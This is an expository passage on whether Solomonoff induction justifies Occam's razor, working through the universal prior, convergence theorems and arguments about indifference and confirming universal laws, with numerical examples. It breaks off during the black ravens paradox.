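# Does Solomonoff induction justify Occam's razor or presuppose it?

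## Occam's razor, programs and the universal prior

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of data will continue by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and its defenders have since presented it as a foundation for Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write that one can now regard the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference as solved. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, concludes that the proposed justification of the razor fails, because the method's preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the data.

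Suppose a source has put out ten 1s and nothing else. Almost anyone would bet that the next digit is 1. But infinitely many other rules, such as "ten 1s, then 0s forever", fit the ten observations as well as "always 1" does. The usual reason for the bet is that "always 1" is simpler. We then need to explain what makes it simpler and why its simplicity should bear on what the source does next. Sometimes it is unclear even which rule is simpler. In Sterkenburg's example, the sequence 010011000, the next digit is 1 if the blocks of equal digits grow by one each time (one 0 and one 1, two of each, three of each) and 0 if the blocks double in length.

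Such examples raise the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. We can suppose without contradiction that the future will differ from the past, so logic alone doesn't justify betting that a pattern will continue. Experience doesn't justify it either, because citing the past success of such bets already assumes that the future will resemble the past. In the mid-twentieth century, Nelson Goodman added that even someone who grants this assumption still has to say which of the countless past regularities to expect to continue. The standard answer to Goodman is to choose the simplest, but we can then ask, as Hume did, what justifies expecting those to continue.

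### Two readings of the razor

On the pragmatic reading of Occam's razor, simpler hypotheses are easier to state and work with. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it gives no reason to predict one eleventh digit over another. On the epistemic reading, preferring simpler hypotheses helps us make true or accurate predictions. Solomonoff's defenders and their critics disagree only about this second claim, the epistemic razor.

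One could defend the epistemic razor by holding that the world is simple. Einstein held a view of this kind about the mathematics of physics. If he was right, simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, but this defence only turns the razor into a premise about the world, which itself needs defending. Sterkenburg therefore requires two things of a successful justification. It must give grounds for thinking that a preference for simplicity leads towards the truth, and it must not assume that the world is simple. A proof can fail the second requirement openly, by including simplicity among its axioms, or less visibly, through the range of hypotheses it admits or the language in which it measures their length.

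"Leading towards the truth" has at least two precise senses. A predictor is reliable for a stated class of possible sources if its probabilities converge to the true ones whenever the true source is in that class. The second sense, optimality, does not require a true source. A predictor is optimal in a stated pool of predictors if its regret against every rival in the pool, meaning how much more total loss it incurs than that rival on the same data, stays low whatever the data turn out to be. Both kinds of result hold only relative to the stated class or pool. A learning method's inductive assumption is whatever it takes for granted about the data before any have arrived, and much of the dispute is about how much Solomonoff's method takes for granted.

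### Hypotheses as measures

In Solomonoff's setting, binary digits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor gives a probability for 0 and for 1. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that one can rephrase other inductive problems, such as classification and regression, as sequence prediction, so the setting is less restrictive than it looks.

A hypothesis in this setting is a measure, that is, a probability for every finite sequence of digits. Write μ(x) for the probability that the data begin with the sequence x. The empty sequence has probability 1, and the probability of x divides without remainder between its two continuations:

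μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is μ(x1)/μ(x). A fair coin corresponds to the measure that gives every sequence of length t the probability 2^(−t). The rule "always 1" corresponds to the measure that gives probability 1 to every sequence of only ones and 0 to every other sequence.

Someone who does not know the right measure can average over several. A Bayesian mixture gives each hypothesis μᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that sum to no more than one, and adds up the weighted probabilities:

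ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

Predicting from ξ by the same division is equivalent to updating the weights by Bayes' rule. After each new digit, the rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the digit, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

A Bayesian might start with three hypotheses about a string of binary digits: a fair coin with weight 0.8, and the rules "always 1" and "ten ones, then zeros" with weight 0.1 each. Observing ten ones multiplies the coin's weight by 1/1024 and leaves the other two weights unchanged. After rescaling, the coin has about 0.4 per cent of the weight and the two rules have about 49.8 per cent each. The mixture therefore gives a probability of exactly one half that the eleventh digit is a 1. The observations cannot separate the two rules because both predict the same ten digits, so a Bayesian who thinks another 1 is more likely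 than a 0 must have given "always 1" more weight than its rival from the start. The dispute over the epistemic razor is largely about what could justify that extra weight.

No term in the mixture's sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every hypothesis μᵢ and every sequence x. The mixture therefore gives each sequence at least a fixed fraction, wᵢ, of the probability that μᵢ gives it. This property is called dominance, and the theorems about the accuracy of Solomonoff's method depend on it.

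### Machines and programs

Solomonoff took his weights from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised clerk who follows a finite list of instructions, reading and writing symbols one square at a time on an unlimited paper tape. A Turing machine is the abstract version of this clerk. Most logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis, that such machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following explicit steps. Turing also showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of all the others. Given a code for any machine and an input for it, the universal machine produces the output that machine would have produced.

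The machines that matter for prediction read their input and write their output one digit at a time, and never erase any output. The input is the program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a given universal machine. A sequence of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of that length. An object's complexity differs between any two universal machines by at most a constant, since each machine can run the other's programs once it has a fixed piece of code.

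### The universal prior

Let a universal machine read the results of fair coin tosses as its program. The universal prior of a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. One can write it as a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all minimal programs p for x

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine produce an output that begins with x and no shorter initial part of it does so. This condition prevents double counting, because any extension of a minimal program also produces x, and the minimal program's weight already covers it. The power of two is the chance that the coin tosses produce the program, which is one in eight for three bits and one in 256 for eight.

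These weights add up to at most one by Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025) proves geometrically in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Each program corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with that program, and a program of n bits has an interval of length 2^(−n). No minimal program is the beginning of another, so the intervals do not overlap and their total length is at most one.

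An invented machine with very few programs is enough to show how the sum works. A real universal machine has infinitely many.

| Program | Output | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | ones forever | 3 |
| 0101 | 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever | 4 |
| 00110100 | ten ones, then zeros forever | 8 |
| 00110101 | ten ones, then nothing more | 8 |
| 0100 followed by any digits | a copy of those digits | 4, plus 1 for each digit |

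After ten ones, the alternating program is ruled out because its second digit was wrong. The copying program must contain all ten ones, so it takes 14 bits. In units of 2^(−15), the program for endless ones contributes 4096, the two eight-bit programs contribute 128 each, and the copying program contributes 2. The total is 4354 units, or about 0.133, which is the prior of ten ones on the invented machine.

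To predict the next bit, we compute the same sum for each continuation. Eleven ones receive 4096 units from the first program and 1 from the copying program, which now needs 15 bits. Ten ones and a zero receive 128 units from the program that switches and 1 from the copying program. The probability of another one is therefore 4097/4354, or about 94 per cent, and that of a zero is 129/4354, or about 3 per cent.

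The rules "always 1" and "ten ones, then zeros" both fit the data perfectly, but the first gets 32 times the weight because its code is five bits shorter. This tendency to favour hypotheses with short descriptions in a stated language is called a simplicity bias, and it depends on the language. If the two rules exchanged their codes, the same calculation would give a 94 per cent probability that the next digit is zero, which is why critics question the choice of machine so closely.

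In ordinary programming languages the switch does tend to make a program longer, because a program that prints n ones and then switches has to contain the number n in some form. Bédard describes a simple code for whole numbers that marks its own end and uses 7 bits for ten and 19 for a thousand. So a switch right at the end of the observed run usually takes more bits to specify as the run grows. There are exceptions, since some huge numbers, such as 2 to the power of 1000, have short descriptions.

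The sum includes every program that fits the data. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this with Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and they present the universal prior as following both his principle and Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity, however, depends only on the shortest program. That program supplies the largest single term in the sum, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the universal prior and Kolmogorov complexity do not correspond exactly, even if one ignores differences of a constant.

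The universal prior is also a Bayesian mixture. On a universal machine, a program can consist of a code cᵢ for another machine, followed by an input for that machine. The programs that begin with cᵢ together contribute 2^(−|cᵢ|) μᵢ(x) to the prior, where μᵢ(x) is the chance that machine i produces x when it reads random digits. Summing over the codes gives Σ 2^(−|cᵢ|) μᵢ(x), which has the form of the mixture above, with the machines as hypotheses and weights set by the lengths of their codes.

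In the worked example, the probabilities of a one and a zero add up to only about 97 per cent. The missing 3 per cent belongs to the program that prints ten ones and then nothing more. Because of such programs, M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure rather than a full measure. We can't remove these programs, because no algorithm can recognise all of them. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as chiefly a formal necessity. A universal machine requires a list that an algorithm can produce, and no algorithm can list all and only the computable measures, but one can list the wider class that contains the semimeasures.

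No algorithm can compute the prior either. The best one can do is run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight to a running total when its output reaches x. The total rises towards M(x) without exceeding it. But a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later, so one can never tell from the calculation how close the total is to M(x). A function that one can approximate from below in this way is called semicomputable. The predictions are not even semicomputable, because each is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can rise or fall as the totals rise.

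### From Carnap to Levin

Solomonoff found the idea of a fixed rule that leads from data to probabilities in the work of Rudolf Carnap, with whom he studied in Chicago around 1951. Carnap's inductive logic aimed to calculate how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis by logic rather than personal opinion. He used symmetry to assign starting probabilities to descriptions of the world in a simple formal language. For sequences of zeros and ones, his best-known proposal, from 1950, makes every possible total of ones equally probable, and every ordering with the same total equally probable. This yields Laplace's rule that if k of the first t digits were ones, the probability that the next is a one is (k + 1)/(t + 2). After ten ones in a row, that probability is 11/12. But the rule ignores order, so on the sequence 010101... it stays near one half forever. As Sterkenburg recounts, Solomonoff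 liked the direct step from data to predictions but objected that Carnap's starting probabilities depended heavily on the language chosen to describe the universe. Hilary Putnam attacked Carnap's programme with a proof that no computable rule can learn every computable pattern.

Solomonoff developed his alternative after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence and published it in 1964 as *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*. One of the paper's several models of prediction is a mixture over computable measures. Others give a sequence more probability the shorter and more numerous its descriptions on a universal machine, and here Solomonoff appealed to Occam's razor by name. Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same notion of complexity in 1965, as did Gregory Chaitin soon afterwards. Bédard traces Solomonoff's version to an interest in induction, Kolmogorov's to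 information and Chaitin's to randomness. Solomonoff's mathematics was loose in places, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made it rigorous. In a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin, Levin defined the class of semicomputable semimeasures, showed that it contains exactly what machines of the kind described above generate from random input, and constructed its universal members as mixtures over the entire class. Sterkenburg therefore calls the universal prior the Solomonoff-Levin measure.

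## What the dominance and convergence theorems prove

The main evidence that Solomonoff's method predicts well is a theorem he published in 1978. If some computable measure generates the data, the expected sum of the method's squared prediction errors is finite, even over infinitely many digits. Thirty years later, Solomonoff wrote in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the result depends crucially on dominance. The rest of the proof consists of taking logarithms and averaging.

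### From dominance to a limit on surprise

By dominance, a mixture ξ satisfies, for every sequence x and every hypothesis μ with weight w,

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

In the worked example, the invented machine's program for endless ones has a weight of 1/8, so the prior of ten ones is at least 0.125 whatever other programs the machine has. Its actual value is 0.133.

The next step turns probabilities into what Bédard calls surprise. If a predictor gave probability q to the digit that then arrived, its surprise is log(1/q) bits, with the logarithm to base 2. A digit with a predicted probability of one half costs one bit, a digit with a probability of one quarter costs two, and a digit predicted with certainty costs nothing. A predictor's probabilities for successive digits multiply to its probability for the whole sequence, so its surprises add up to log(1/ξ(x)). Taking logarithms on both sides of the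 inequality gives

log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/μ(x)) + log(1/w)

On any sequence of any length, then, the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of μ by at most log(1/w) bits. This bound holds wherever the data came from, and the argument for optimality uses it in this form. Solomonoff's theorem also assumes that μ is the true source.

### The 1978 theorem

If μ generates the data, we can average the difference between the two total surprises over all the sequences that μ might produce. This average is the relative entropy between μ and ξ. Writing x for the first n digits and E for the average under μ, we get

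Dₙ = E log(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/w)

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the limit is the same for a hundred digits as for a billion.

Dₙ is also a sum of contributions from the separate rounds. If the true probability of a 1 in some round is p and the mixture predicts q, that round contributes

d = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Assigning heads a probability of 3/4 when the coin is fair, for instance, contributes about 0.21 bits. In a single round the mixture's surprise may be lower than the true measure's, but on average a wrong probability always increases it. Since no round's contribution is negative, none can offset another, and the contributions from all rounds, however many there are, total at most log(1/w) bits.

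Solomonoff stated the theorem in terms of squared errors. Pinsker's inequality makes a round's relative entropy at least 2(p − q)² when we use natural logarithms. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

Σ E(p − q)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w)

For a weight of 2^(−10), the right-hand side is about 3.5. For the universal prior, Solomonoff puts ln(1/w) at roughly K ln 2, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. The total expected squared error in predicting a source whose shortest description takes 500 bits is therefore at most about 173. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, uses log loss and notes that the theorem also holds for other standard measures of error, at least when the sources are full measures. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, extends the result from binary digits to any finite alphabet.

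Because the universal prior is a semimeasure, Solomonoff rescales its predicted probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step so that they add to one. In the worked example, this raises the probability of another 1 from about 94 to 97 per cent. Péter Gács later proved the theorem without the rescaling, though with a larger upper bound on the total error.

### Why a finite total forces convergence

The theorem shows that the average total squared error is finite, which implies that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Suppose instead that, with some positive probability, the predictions missed the true ones by more than 0.1 infinitely often. Each miss would add more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the total would be infinite on those sequences. Because those sequences have positive probability, the average would be infinite too, which contradicts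 the theorem. The same argument works for any positive margin. In the terms of the razor debate, the mixture is reliable for its class.

The total also limits how often large errors occur. The expected number of rounds in which the mixture misses by more than ε is at most the total divided by ε². With a weight of 2^(−10), the mixture misses by more than 0.1, on average, in at most about 347 of infinitely many rounds.

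A bound on the expected total error still allows a small chance of a very large total. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that such totals are rare. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The expected total is at most ln(1/w), and the chance that the total reaches ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2). For a weight w of 2^(−10), the expected total is at most 6.9, and the chance of a total of 17 or more is below one per cent. The bound on the expected total alone would only show that this chance is at most about 41 per cent.

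Solomonoff also inferred that the individual errors must shrink faster than 1/n, which is a little too strong. For example, if the error is 1/k² in round 2^k and zero in all other rounds, the total is finite, but the error in round 1024 is 1/100, about ten times as large as 1/1024. Rathmanner and Hutter more carefully say that, for deterministic sources, the probability of a wrong digit in round t is below 1/t in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

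### A true rule with a weight of 2^(−10)

For example, suppose the true hypothesis is a rule that fixes every digit, and the mixture gives it a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1024. The rule assigns probability 1 to its own sequence, so by dominance the mixture always assigns a probability of at least 1/1024 to the digits seen so far.

The probability the mixture gives to the true digits so far is the product of the probabilities it gave to each one as it arrived. Whenever the mixture gives the true digit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half. Eleven such rounds would bring it to 1/2048 or lower, but by dominance it is never below 1/1024. So there are at most ten such rounds, however long the sequence runs. Measured in bits, the mixture's total surprise is at most 10, and each such round adds at least one bit.

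We can use the same count for milder errors. The true digit receives a probability of 0.9 or less in at most 65 rounds, and 0.99 or less in at most 689. These limits hold with certainty, not just on average, because a deterministic source can produce only one sequence.

Some mixtures reach the ten-bit limit. One example has 1024 rules with equal weights, one for each string of ten binary digits, and every rule predicts zeros after its string. In each of the first ten rounds, half of the surviving rules predict a 1 and half predict a 0, so the mixture gives the true digit a probability of one half. After the tenth digit only the true rule survives, and the mixture makes no further errors. This happens whichever of the 1024 rules is true, so no proof could lower the limit for all mixtures.

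We can also add up the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong digits. If the true digit gets probability q, the wrong one gets 1 − q, which is never more than ln(1/q). The total is therefore at most ln 1024, or about 6.9. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* applies these inequalities to the universal prior and finds that the number of prediction errors is on the order of the sequence's complexity.

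Random sources need a different comparison, because even someone who knows a coin's exact bias keeps guessing wrong. Call this person the informed predictor. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the informed predictor's total expected loss L with the mixture's total L′, where each wrong decision costs between 0 and 1:

(√L′ − √L)² ≤ 2 ln(1/w)

With a weight of 2^(−10), the mixture has lost at most about 1,249 when the informed predictor has lost 1,000, and at most about 102,400 when that predictor has lost 100,000. The excess may grow without limit, but the bound on it falls from about 25 per cent of the informed predictor's loss to about 2.4 per cent. For a deterministic source, the informed predictor loses nothing, and the formula limits the mixture to about 1.4 errors for each bit of a program that generates the sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same figure.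 The halving argument lowers this limit to one error per bit.

### Any countable class of hypotheses

The proof needs a list of hypotheses, positive weights that add up to no more than one, and a true source on the list. It does not use programs, machines or computation. The same bound therefore holds for a mixture over three coins, the 1024 rules just described, or any other countable class, meaning one whose members one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Statisticians call this result Bayesian consistency.

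Sterkenburg proves the general result first and then applies it to the class of all computable measures, which is countable because there are only countably many Turing machines. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, also begin with an arbitrary countable class, where the squared error is of order log(1/w), and then obtain Solomonoff's case by making the weights proportional to 2^(−K). The 1978 theorem is thus an instance of Bayesian consistency, distinguished by the breadth of its class. Hutter considers it a very weak assumption that the truth lies in this class, but his critics disagree.

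For full measures, consistency covers more than the next digit. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a predictor's probabilities merge with the source's if the predictor gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the source. Merging means that, with probability one, the two sets of probabilities converge for all future events at once, including events that depend on infinitely many digits, such as "no further 0 will ever appear". Dominance guarantees the theorem's condition, and Sterkenburg derives Bayesian consistency from the theorem.

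The proof breaks down for an uncountable class, such as all coins with a bias anywhere between 0 and 1. Positive weights for uncountably many hypotheses would add up to more than one, so a Bayesian has to spread the weight continuously, which gives each single bias zero weight. Dominance then gives no limit. Laplace's rule, which comes from spreading the weight evenly over the biases, gives a run of n ones the probability 1/(n + 1). If the source produces only ones, the total surprise is therefore log(n + 1) bits, which reaches 10 bits after 1,023 digits and 20 bits after about a million, and grows without limit. The predictions still converge, since the probability of a 0 after n ones is 1/(n + 2). For smooth classes like this one, Rathmanner and Hutter report that the total error grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

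### What the proofs leave open

A limit on the total error does not determine when the errors will occur. Suppose that on the invented machine the true rule is "ten ones, then zeros", which has an eight-bit code. The mixture's total surprise can then be at most 8 bits. The first ten digits use 2.9 of them. The eleventh digit is a zero, which the mixture gave a probability of only 3 per cent, so it uses another 5.1 bits and leaves about a hundredth of a bit for all later digits. If the true rule had been "always 1", with its three-bit code, the same ten ones would have used 2.9 of the 3 bits, leaving little room for later errors. Someone who has seen only the ten ones cannot tell which rule is true. A rule can also switch after a million digits, and the theorem allows a very bad prediction after a long run of excellent ones.

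Rathmanner and Hutter describe a bound on future errors that depends, apart from a term for the number of observations and a constant, on how many bits are needed to describe the source given the data already seen. If the source repeats the same million-bit image, the original bound allows errors on the order of a million, but the new bound is small after one copy of the image. If the future looks nothing like the past, the new bound is almost as large as the original.

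Solomonoff makes a similar point with a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and is then given questions about linguistics, where it starts making larger errors again. The theorem still holds, because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so the limit on the system's total error was higher from the start. The theorem does not provide Hume's missing premise, that the future will resemble the past. However sharply a computable source departs from its past, the theorem still holds, only with a larger limit on the total error.

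If the source lies outside the class, the proof gives no guarantee. For example, a mixture could give equal weights to two coins, one landing heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, when the true coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. When heads lead by three, the odds are 729 to 1 and the mixture predicts heads with a probability of nearly 0.9. In a long series of fair tosses, one side is usually well ahead, but the lead keeps switching between heads and tails. The predictions therefore swing between about 0.9 and 0.1 forever, and the average squared error per round approaches 0.16, so the total squared error grows without bound.

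Hutter shows that a bound still holds for some sources outside the class. If the class contains a measure whose total relative entropy from the true source never exceeds c, the original bound holds with c added. The two-coin mixture does not meet this condition, because the relative entropy from the fair coin to either biased coin grows by about 0.74 bits with every toss.

Guarantees about the distant future are even harder to extend. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition in the Blackwell-Dubins theorem is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. The universal prior cannot satisfy it for every possible coin. A coin with bias r almost certainly has a long-run frequency of heads of exactly r. These outcomes are mutually exclusive for different values of r, so no predictor can give positive probability to more than countably many of them. *Nonparametric General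 Reinforcement Learning* therefore does not consider it a failure that Solomonoff's prior does not merge with every such coin.

Even when the true source is in the class, convergence is guaranteed only with probability one, so it can fail on particular sequences. A fair coin could land heads forever, though with probability zero. A mixture that includes both the fair coin and the rule "always heads" would then assign heads a probability approaching one, while the true probability stayed at one half.

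Convergence can also fail on sequences that are typical in a precise sense. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a measure if it passes every test for typical behaviour that an algorithm could in principle carry out. Hutter and Muchnik proved that, for at least one version of the universal prior and one computable measure, the predictions fail to converge on a Martin-Löf random sequence. They left open whether this is true of every version. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, characterise Martin-Löf random sequences as, roughly, those on which the relative entropies add up to a finite total for every computable predictor whose expected total is finite. This is compatible with Hutter and Muchnik's result because the universal prior is not computable. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of the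 prior, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

Finally, the theorem does not imply that the true hypothesis is simple, or even likely to be simple. The proof takes the weights as given and does not depend on how often each kind of source occurs. If the true source has a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), the predictions still converge with probability one, but the limit on the total surprise is a million bits instead of ten.

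Accurate predictions do not show which hypothesis is true. One hypothesis might say that a coin is always fair, and another that it has a 60 per cent chance of heads on the first toss and is fair from then on. After the first toss the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so their relative weights stop changing. If the first hypothesis started with ten times the weight of the second because its description is shorter, it keeps at least eight times the weight forever, even if the second is true and every later prediction is exactly right.

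## The case that the theorems vindicate a preference for short programs

Although the convergence theorem does not imply that the true hypothesis is simple, Solomonoff's defenders think it supports the epistemic razor by showing that a method that prefers simplicity predicts accurately. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi make this claim in the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes. They write that many people believe a theory predicts better the more it compresses the data, but that apparently nobody had rigorously proved this. They set out to show that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for prediction in Solomonoff's style.

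### The two-step argument

Sterkenburg rejects the argument, but he gives the clearest statement of it:

1. Solomonoff's predictors favour continuations that make the data more compressible.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that favour compressible continuations are reliable in essentially every case.

The first premise comes from the definition of the universal prior. The more likely next digit is the one whose extended sequence has the larger prior, and that sequence usually has the shorter programs. The premise also equates simplicity with compressibility, as Li and Vitányi do when they regard low Kolmogorov complexity as an objective and absolute definition of simplicity.

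The second premise is the 1978 theorem. "Essentially every case" means every computable source, and defenders consider this hardly a restriction.

The argument doesn't require simple sources to be common, since the theorem covers complicated ones too. It therefore seems to meet both requirements for a justification of the razor, because it connects simplicity with accuracy without assuming that the world is simple. But its conclusion is only that a preference for simplicity is enough for reliability, so predictors without that preference might be just as reliable.

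Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues for something stronger, namely that no other reasonable choice of weights gives essentially better error bounds. Suppose someone proposes rival weights w′, and a program of K(w′) bits can approximate them from below. Then every hypothesis μ satisfies, up to a constant,

K(μ) ≤ log(1/w′(μ)) + K(w′)

This is because the rival weights can be used to name hypotheses. By the converse of Kraft's inequality, which Bédard also proves, a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−500) can have a name of about 500 bits. A description of the rival weights followed by this name identifies the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's shortest description cannot be much longer than the two combined.

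The universal prior, with weights of 2^(−K), limits the total surprise to K(μ) bits, while the rival weights limit it to log(1/w′(μ)) bits. If the rival weights take 100 bits to describe and give the true source a weight of 2^(−500), the rival's limit is 500 bits and the universal prior's is at most about 600. The universal prior's limit can therefore be at most about 100 bits higher than the rival's, but it can be far lower. If the same source has a 50-bit description, for example, the universal prior's limit is 50 bits. Hutter adds a counting argument that, for most sources, any predictor must make on the order of K(μ) errors.

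This is a good reason to prefer the universal prior to any particular rival with a short description. The reason is weaker against rivals with long descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Epicurus and Occam

Hutter arrives at the weights 2^(−K) by combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep in mind every explanation that fits the observations. One of Epicurus's followers gave the example of a dead body seen from far away. The person may have died of poison, disease or an attack, and an observer who cannot come closer cannot tell which.

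The advice does not settle how strongly to believe each explanation, and believing them all equally would be a mistake. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. If these explanations deserved equal belief, nobody could use a watch to tell the time. Equal belief is also impossible for an infinite list of hypotheses, since any equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

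Occam's advice, in its strict form, is to discard every hypothesis except the simplest one that fits. The universal prior is a compromise between this and Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits. It gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight, but gives less weight to those with longer descriptions.

These requirements do not determine the weights, because 2^(−2K) satisfies them too. Hutter writes only that they suggest 2^(−K). His comparison of error bounds does favour 2^(−K), since weights of 2^(−2K) would double the limit on the total surprise.

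### The argument from indifference

One can also derive the universal prior without mentioning simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter suppose that a deterministic program of at most ℓ bits generates the world's data. They have no reason to prefer one program to another, so they give each of the 2^ℓ strings of exactly ℓ bits the same probability.

Shorter programs are on this list too, because adding bits to the end of a program does not change what it prints. A program of k bits has 2^(ℓ−k) padded versions, so its share of the list is 2^(−k), however large ℓ is. The shares of all the programs that print x add up to M(x), which is also the chance that a machine fed fair coin tosses prints x.

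On the invented machine from the worked example, 4,096 of the 32,768 possible 15-bit strings begin with the three-bit program for endless ones, and only 128 begin with the eight-bit program that switches to zeros. If we pick a string at random and it prints ten ones, the chance that it prints another 1 is the same 94 per cent as before. Short programs are more probable because there are more ways to pad them to 15 bits, not because we specified a preference for them.

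Indifference gives a different answer if we apply it to the data instead of the programs. If all sequences of eleven binary digits are equally likely, ten 1s followed by another 1 has the same probability, 1/2048, as ten 1s followed by a 0, so we can learn nothing about the eleventh digit from the first ten. The no-free-lunch theorems show more generally that, averaged over all possible data sets, every learning algorithm does equally well. Hutter replies that the universal machine avoids this result because it turns equal probabilities for programs into unequal probabilities for data.

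Rathmanner and Hutter call the derivation "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". It is the most striking part of their case, since simplicity appears in the conclusion but not in the premises. They still have to explain why we should be indifferent between programs rather than between data sets. They answer that indifference between data sets is absurd, because nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. They add that Solomonoff's method assumes only that the world has some structure, without specifying which kind. That assumption is modest, but it is still about the world, so Hume's question applies to it too. Sterkenburg also objects that the coin tosses are dispensable.

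The derivation began with a deterministic world, but its result also covers random sources. Uncertainty about which deterministic program is correct produces probabilities, just as someone can be 60 per cent sure there is a cat behind a door even though the cat is either there or not.

### Confirming universal laws

Defenders also credit the universal prior with solving problems that earlier theories of induction left unsolved. One is how observations can support a universal law such as "all ravens are black".

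Laplace's rule handles such laws badly. After n black ravens and no others, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that the next k ravens will all be black. For any fixed k, this approaches one as n grows. But if there are infinitely many ravens, the law covers every k, and the probability falls to zero as k grows, so no number of observed black ravens can raise the law's probability above zero. The same is true of Carnap's early systems, whose predictions for such data follow Laplace's rule or a generalisation of it.

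The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed in 2004 that assuming a finite population would solve the problem. If there are N ravens and the n observed so far are all black, the probability that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is positive. Rathmanner and Hutter object that this probability is far too small. After 1,000 black ravens out of a million, it is only 0.1 per cent, yet ornithologists who have seen a small fraction of all ravens are confident of the law.

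Their remedy is to give the law a positive weight. Suppose we put half the weight on "all ravens are black" and spread the other half evenly over all possible proportions of black ravens. The probability that n observed ravens are all black is 1 under the law and 1/(n + 1) under the spread-out half. By Bayes' rule, after we see n black ravens, the probability of the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

| Black ravens seen | Laplace's rule, infinitely many ravens | Laplace's rule, one million ravens | Half the weight on the law |
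|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.001% | 92% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10% | 99.999% |

A single white raven reduces the law's probability to zero, and from then on the predictions are the same as Laplace's.

Putting extra weight on this one law is arbitrary, though. A coin might be exactly fair, a die might show a six exactly one time in six, and a physical constant might involve π. We cannot give positive weight to each of the uncountably many proportions between 0 and 1. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable proportion, and more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as the natural extension of the remedy.

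On the invented machine, "always 1" starts with a weight of one eighth, rises to 94 per cent after ten ones, and reaches 99.98 per cent after an eleventh, which rules out the programs that stop or switch after ten. With the full universal prior, the probability of "all ravens are black" approaches one if the law is true and some computable process selects the ravens, even if they are not a random sample.

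After n ones, the universal prior gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This is below 1/n for most n, but it jumps when n has a short description. The method therefore assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise after exactly 1,000,000 sunrises than after 982,093. Hutter admits that this looks odd but defends it, pointing out that people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 and that cells in an early embryo double in number. He also notes that the jumps add up to a finite total, and that someone unsure of the exact count would average them out.

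The universal prior's ability to confirm universal laws is an advantage over Laplace's and Carnap's methods. But confirming a law requires only that the prior give it positive weight, and the half-and-half mixture does this for a given law without measuring the length of any program. The universal prior adds a single rule that gives positive weight to every computable law.

### The black ravens paradox

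A second puzzle about ravens is that seeing a white sock apparently supports the claim that all ravens are black. Seeing a black raven seems to support "all ravens are black". By the same reasoning, seeing a non-black thing that is not a raven, such as a white sock, supports "all non-black things are non-ravens". The two statements are logically equivalent, so evidence for one should also support the other.

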